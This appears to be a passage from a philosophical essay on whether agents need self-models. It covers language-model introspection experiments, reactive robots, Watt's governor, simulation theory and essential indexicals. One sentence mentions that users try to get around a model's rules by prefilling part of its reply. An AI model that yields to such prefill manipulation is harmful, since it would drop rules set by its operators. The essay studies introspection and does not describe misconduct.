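None of these experiments tests a model on the choice counterfactuals that an explanation needs. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have made it judge the risk low. If the judgment changes at 110, "a pressure of 80" is true but unhelpful, because a much smaller drop would have been enough, and "a pressure of 130" is false, because the model would still have judged the risk high.

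In 2025, researchers tested whether seven language models could say how a case would have to change for their own prediction to change. They first recorded each model's prediction for every case in a simple table of data, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. When asked for any change that would alter the prediction, the models almost always named one that worked, but it was often larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually named one that was too small to work. The strongest models did only slightly better than the weaker ones. In their written reasoning, the models didn't try to work out how they would respond to the altered case, and prompting them to do so hardly helped.

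General knowledge is enough to answer the easy version of this question, because anyone can guess that a much lower blood pressure means less risk. But the smallest change that would alter the answer depends on the particular model. An AI agent that could question a fresh copy of itself would not need to know that change in advance. It could try a pressure halfway between 80 and 135, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the threshold to the nearest whole number in about six tries. Debrief explained the fighter pilot's decisions in much the same way.

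Researchers can also train models to explain their own computations. Atkinson and colleagues report that when Belinda Li and colleagues did this in 2025, a model needed much less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain a different model. This suggests that the model starts with some usable information about itself. However, *Did I See It or Think It?* notes that trained reports may also rely on signals that merely accompany the state being reported. Training therefore does not guarantee that an explanation will be accurate in unfamiliar cases.

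### One self-model or many small abilities?

The experiments have different explanations. General knowledge accounts for the description of addition and the guesses about temperature, learned facts are probably enough to explain Macbeth's preferences, and self-simulation fits the predictions of short answers. Only the results with inserted thoughts require the model to be sensitive to its present internal state. This sensitivity is unreliable and may do little more than detect that something is unusual.

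A model with a general self-model should be able to use the same structure to answer many different questions about itself. There is little sign of this so far. In Opus 4.1, detection of inserted thoughts worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the judgment about "bread" depended on a layer slightly past the middle. Lindsey considers several narrow mechanisms the simplest explanation. A more general ability may yet appear, since Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the earlier Claude models he tested, and newer models have since overtaken the ones he tested.

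Language models may acquire some self-knowledge when developers train them to take part in conversations, because it then matters which words are their own. Learning to predict other people's text gives a model little reason to represent how it makes its own choices. In conversation, people often try to get around a model's rules by writing part of its reply for it, and Lindsey suggests that checking words against earlier intentions may help a model detect this. Consistent with this explanation, both he and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models trained only to predict text could not reliably detect inserted thoughts.

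## Acting without representing oneself

The language model that learned Macbeth's preferences made good choices long before it could report those preferences, and much simpler machines act well without having anything to report. Some roboticists and philosophers have concluded that skilled action needs no model of the self, and a few have concluded that it needs no internal representations at all.

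### Robots that look again

Rodney Brooks built robots out of layers that each connect sensors to motors. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* describes a robot with three such layers. The lowest steers it away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it head for places it can see in the distance. The layers work without a central model. Brooks called the world its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair whenever it needs to has little use for a record of where the chair was a minute ago.

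Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered through offices collecting empty drinks cans. One part of its control system found a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with the can, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm reached forward once the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. The hand would also have closed if a person had placed a can between its fingers.

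Herbert needed no map or plan, but its arm responded to a signal about the robot's wheels. That signal is a very crude self-representation, and Brooks did not object to internal states of this kind. A historical review that shares his paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that critics took him to advocate "absolutely no representation". He was rejecting one kind of representation, an objective model that identifies every object and tracks it over time.

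The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and each wheel turns faster when the sensor connected to it receives more light. If each sensor is connected to the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the lamp speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) shows the paths that both kinds of vehicle follow. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression, although the vehicles differ only in their wiring.

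These vehicles work only as long as they stay as their builder made them. If someone crossed the timid one's wires, it would drive at the lamp, and nothing in it would register the change. Even the six-legged robot that recovered from damage without diagnosing it had to detect that it had slowed down.

### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder (1995) used the example of a machine with a more demanding job, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. An engine speeds up when its load falls or its fire burns hotter, but a cotton mill needs it to run at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns the governor's vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, closing it to slow the engine as they rise and opening it to speed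 the engine up as they fall.

If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, s the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the strength of gravity and v the rate at which the angle is changing, then the angle accelerates at

s² cos θ sin θ − (g / l) sin θ − rv.

The first term is the effect of rotation, which swings the arms outwards, the second is gravity, which pulls them down, and the third is friction, with r setting its strength. The arms come to rest where the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = g / (l s²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute, 60 degrees at 60 turns and 69 degrees at 70.

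A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction, moving the valve and starting again. Van Gelder thought that Watt's device has no such separate steps, and that it is misleading to say the angle of its arms represents the speed of the engine. The arms lag whenever the speed changes, so the angle matches the speed only when the speed is steady. Above all, the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour, and he considered this relationship too subtle to describe as one thing representing another.

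Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that one can't understand Watt's governor without the idea of representation. A valve cannot respond directly to the speed of a wheel, so Watt added arms whose angle depends on the speed and controls the valve. The angle therefore stands in for the speed. The arms may lag behind changes in speed, but a representation can be late or inaccurate, as a slow fuel gauge is. The arms and the speed also affect each other, but this doesn't stop the arms from representing the speed. A speedometer still shows a car's speed when the driver brakes in response to it.

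The smooth equations also leave open whether the governor divides into parts with separate jobs. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* (2022) points out that van Gelder's equation for the arms treats the engine's speed as fixed, while a second equation lets the speed vary with the valve. Describing the governor this way is a modelling choice. Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed mainly because they conceived of representation differently. Their views were closer than they look, since van Gelder, writing with Robert Port, accepted that dynamical models leave plenty of room for representation.

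Bechtel's account of the arms is more convincing, because it explains why they are there. But it does little to support the case for self-models. If we count the engine and the governor as one machine, the angle of the arms represents the speed of the machine's own wheel, so it is a self-representation. Even so, the machine has no way to distinguish a slow engine from a rusty hinge that holds the arms down, and no information about how it responds to either. It still regulates itself well, so it is a good counterexample to the claim that self-regulation requires a self-model, whether or not the arms represent anything.

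An observer could assign the governor beliefs, as with the thermostat, but that would not give it any new abilities. The theorems about versatile agents don't apply to it, because it has only one goal.

### Problems that are hungry for representation

Having only one goal is also the governor's main weakness as an example. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that the machines in these arguments always have a suitable signal to respond to. They called a problem *representation-hungry* if it concerns something absent, such as a past event or tomorrow's coffee, or something with no single physical sign, which they called abstract. The pope's possessions are abstract in this sense because a ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike.

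Among macaques, for example, support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. Nothing they can currently see explains this, so they seem to carry some record of who groomed whom.

In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin stresses that Clark and Toribio never meant this as a proof. They allowed that someone might one day explain such behaviour without representations, and complained only that nobody had. Facchin also rejects the complaint's underlying assumption that when a target is absent, the surroundings usually lack information about it too. In his example, Benedetta lands at an airport 60 kilometres north of Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been there and has no mental map of the city,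 but she finds the cathedral by following signs, reading the metro map and counting three stops.

Responding to abstract targets does not always require much internal machinery either. A female cricket has to pick out a male's song from other night sounds. Facchin describes how the shape of the cricket's body filters out the rest by making her practically deaf to them.

The example of Benedetta shows that an agent can reach an absent target without storing its location. It doesn't show that she has no representations, and Facchin says he is not trying to prove that. She has to remember that she is going to the cathedral, and she has to follow the signs to the metro rather than those to the toilets. *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (Degenaar and Myin, 2014) argues that absent and abstract targets cannot settle the dispute, because whether thinking about them requires representations depends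 on whether more basic forms of cognition do.

Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* discusses actions that extend over time. The household robot's stew is one example. The robot's decision to start cooking at two o'clock depends on whether it will stir at four, but nothing in the kitchen at two indicates whether it will.

Choice counterfactuals are representation-hungry too. An owner who asks what the robot would have done had it known about the nap is asking about an afternoon that never happened. The robot might get the answer from its surroundings, for example by asking someone who knows its habits, just as Lloyd could have asked his wife what he would order. If nobody has seen the robot in such a situation, nothing in the house will show the answer. But the robot contains the mechanism that would have made the decision, and perhaps the robot can consult that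 mechanism much as Brooks's robots consult the world.

### Looking outwards to answer questions about oneself

The philosopher Gareth Evans described the simplest way of doing this in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I think about armies, alliances and governments, just as I would if asked whether there *will* be one. I don't search my mind for a belief. If I conclude that there will be a war, I can say that I believe it. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of belief, because I look through the question about myself to a question about the world.

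A robot could follow the same procedure with a single rule. When asked whether it thinks its owner will be home by six, it checks the calendar and the traffic, concludes that the owner will be, and puts "I think" in front of the conclusion. It needs a model of its environment and the rule, but no record of its own beliefs. Evans added that someone who had mastered only this procedure would not fully understand what they were saying, because understanding "I believe it" also requires knowing what it would be for someone else to believe it.

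The procedure yields the belief a person forms when asked, which may differ from the one they held before. It also fails when a person's considered judgment does not control what they do. A nervous passenger may review the accident statistics, sincerely conclude that the flight is safe, and still grip the armrest.

In 1986, the philosopher Robert Gordon extended the idea to choices. To find out what I would do if I heard footsteps in the basement, I pretend that I hear them and ask myself what to do now. My fear of burglars, my knowledge of the house and the position of the telephone all influence the answer, as they would a real decision. I don't have to know that they influence me, or how much. Language models may also predict their own short answers through this kind of self-simulation.

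### Where self-simulation goes wrong

Self-simulation works if the same process handles the imagined case and would handle the real one, and if the imagined case includes everything that would affect that process in the real case.

| Question for the robot | Can it find out by running its present decision process? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Would you wait if you knew I was asleep? | Yes, if the imagined afternoon is accurate | Nothing |
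| What would you do with an almost empty battery? | Only if low charge affects the imagined decision as it would a real one | A way to imitate the effects of low charge |
| What would you do if you cared less about crumbs? | No | Knowledge of which part of the process to change |
| Would you have waited last March? | Not if it has had an update since | The old program, and what it knew at the time |

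Suppose the robot considers fewer options when its battery is low, to save power. If it is fully charged and imagines having a low battery, it will consider the imagined case thoroughly and predict a more careful choice than it would really make.

People make the same kind of mistake. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. When Milgram described the situation to other people, all of them predicted that they would refuse at some point. But in his first published experiment, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the highest setting. Imagining the instructions evidently didn't reproduce the pressure of having the experimenter in the room. Some of the people making predictions may also have said what they hoped was true, so their answers may not show exactly what their simulations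 produced.

In 1992, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used errors like these to argue against simulation. If people predict choices by running their own decision process, they should predict the effect of position on shoppers without knowing about it, because their own process has the same bias. Yet people who hear about the stockings don't expect the effect. A defender of simulation can reply that a bias that depends on examining four pairs in a row may not arise in people who only imagine the row. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it must accept that simulation is unreliable whenever a choice depends on details that imagination leaves out.

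To find out what it would do if it cared less about crumbs, the robot has to alter a copy of its own decision process rather than just imagine a different carpet, so it must identify which part of that process makes crumbs matter. This requires the kind of theory McCarthy described, whose components can be changed separately. The robot needs such a theory both to answer its owner and to decide whether to accept an update.

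A robot can account for its past choices more easily if, like Debrief, it has kept the right records. Without them, a robot that has since been updated will report what it would do today. It may also have learned since then that the vacuuming woke its owner, and unless it can set that knowledge aside, it will conclude too readily that it would have waited.

### Can a system be its own model?

One could object that self-simulation involves no self-model, because a robot that runs its own decision process is just using that process and is no more a model of itself than a ship on a sea trial is.

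However, the robot can use an imagined run to test an action without breaking a vase or waking anyone, much as a shipbuilder tests a scale model in a tank. The run can also be wrong about the robot, as in the case of the empty battery. And the robot can use it to answer questions about how it chooses, which is all that Minsky's definition requires. I see no good reason to demand a separate description as well.

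This doesn't turn every policy into a self-model. Braitenberg's vehicle has a policy, but it can't determine how it would respond to a lamp on its left unless a lamp is there. To have a model of its policy as well, a system must be able to simulate itself by disconnecting its decision process from its motors, giving that process a made-up situation, and treating the output as a prediction of what it would do instead of a command.

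Self-simulation is therefore a kind of self-model that requires few resources and no updating when the process changes. But it shows only what the robot chooses, and finding the reasons requires reruns like Debrief's.

### The shopper and the two gods

The arguments so far concern how much an agent must know about its body or its choices. Some philosophers argue separately that an agent must at least be able to think of itself *as itself*.

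In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart. Coming to believe "*I* am making a mess" changed his behaviour, although he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making one.

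The belief "I am making a mess" explains the change in John Perry's behaviour better than any belief that replaces "I" with a name or description. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well. Words for times and places are also hard to replace. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits still in his office until he realises that it starts *now*. A lost hiker may know the whole guidebook and still not move until he recognises that *this* is the trail it describes.

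In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagined a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Learning this would not teach him a new fact about the world, because he already knows them all.

Lewis concluded that what we believe is always a property we ascribe to ourselves. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. This seems to put the self into every belief, but only as the one who does the ascribing. The theory doesn't require the believer to have a symbol in his head that stands for him.

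Lewis also discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in a library. He can read his own biography and a detailed description of the library without learning who or where he is. Lewis remarks that the library evidently has no maps with a dot marked "location of this map". The philosopher Jenann Ismael has developed this comparison. Even a detailed map can't guide people who don't know where they are on it, so a system that steers by a map needs something that works as a "you are here" mark. A printed dot is enough for a map fixed to the wall of a metro station, but if the map travels with its user, the dot's position has to be updated as the user moves.

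Ismael's argument applies to agents that use such descriptions to guide their actions. Jay Evans's *Architects of Our Own Experience* (2024) summarises her later view that self-governing systems use representation to free their behaviour from the immediate control of their surroundings, so that they can deliberate. The steam-engine governor can't do this, and it doesn't need a dot to represent itself.

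### Thought that leaves the thinker out

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry himself limited his argument. He imagined people who live in a small place called Z-land, never travel, and know nothing of the weather elsewhere. When they say "It is raining", they mean that it is raining in Z-land, but they don't need to mention or even think of the place. Their thought is about Z-land because they live there.

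Much of what we think about our surroundings may be about ourselves in the same way. When I see a cup within reach and pick it up, it matters that it is within *my* reach. But I don't have to represent whose reach it is, because I always see things from where I am and can only move my own arm. In Perry (2023), *On Knowing Who I Am*, a soldier performs heroic deeds, is injured and forgets who he is. Such a man may not realise that a story about the hero is about him, but he can still pick up a cup.

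The professor could similarly do without the thought "It is now noon" if he had an alarm clock. The clock rings at noon because of how its parts are connected, and it doesn't have to represent noon as the present.

Ruth Millikan raised a different objection in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). The word "I" is an indexical, which means its reference depends on who uses it. Millikan accepted that each of us has an inner name for ourselves with a special connection to action. But she argued that the name in her head is not an indexical, since it always refers to Ruth Millikan. It is special because she knows how to move the person it names. Ball's *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* similarly argues that there are no indexical thoughts if the mind is a computational system working with inner representations.

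Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), arguing that Perry's shopper is an ordinary example of not knowing that two descriptions fit the same person. Someone who wants to thank Superman, and knows that Clark Kent is next door, won't go there until she realises that he is Superman. Replacing one name with the other also ruins the explanation of her behaviour, yet nobody concludes that the name "Superman" is essential to action.

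The two gods are harder to explain in this way, since they already know which descriptions fit the same god. Perry gave a more everyday case in 1977. You and I may both believe that a bear is about to attack me, and both want me to survive, yet I curl up and you run for help.

Cappelen and Dever answer that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. Your beliefs and desires and mine may support the same conclusion, that I should curl up and you should run. I carry out the part about me because curling up is in my inventory and your running isn't. Perry still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally intended.

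### Two robots and a staircase

Suppose two household robots of the same make, Unit 7 and Unit 8, share a database that lists the position of everything in the house, including both robots. Unit 8 is rolling backwards towards the top of the stairs. Both robots have the information that Unit 8 should stop at once and Unit 7 should carry on mopping.

If the two robots run the same deterministic program and the database is their only input, they will issue the same command. But the right command is different for each, so at least one will do the wrong thing. More information about the house won't help if both robots receive it. For both to act correctly, something has to differ between them, and it could be any of several things.

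- Unit 8 has a sensor underneath that detects a drop and stops its wheels. It needs no thought about which robot it is, just as the people of Z-land need no thought about where it is raining.
- Both programs issue the full set of commands, "Unit 7 mops, Unit 8 stops", and each robot's motors obey only the part with its own number. This is roughly Cappelen and Dever's inventory.
- Each robot has its own number in memory and uses it to find itself in the database. The number serves as the dot on Ismael's map, and as a name of the kind Millikan described.

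A robot that has lost its number could recover it by turning slightly and checking which database entry shows the same turn, as long as the other robot doesn't make the same movement. The humanoid found its own body on camera in a similar way. The method works because the robot's commands move only its own wheels, and the robot doesn't need a description of itself to make use of this.

Perry and Lewis are therefore right that a complete description of the world is not enough for action, but their critics are also right that the wiring of a sensor or a motor can supply what is missing, without a thought containing "I". A robot needs more than wiring when it has to reason about itself from information that could be about any robot. If the owner leaves a message that the robot with the cracked wheel should stay off the stairs, Unit 8 has to work out whether the message is about Unit 8 before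 it can plan its route.

Even then, it needs to know very little about itself. One of Lewis's gods might discover that he is the one on the tallest mountain, and therefore the one who throws manna. He would still have to find out separately whether he would have thrown thunderbolts if he had lived on the coldest mountain.
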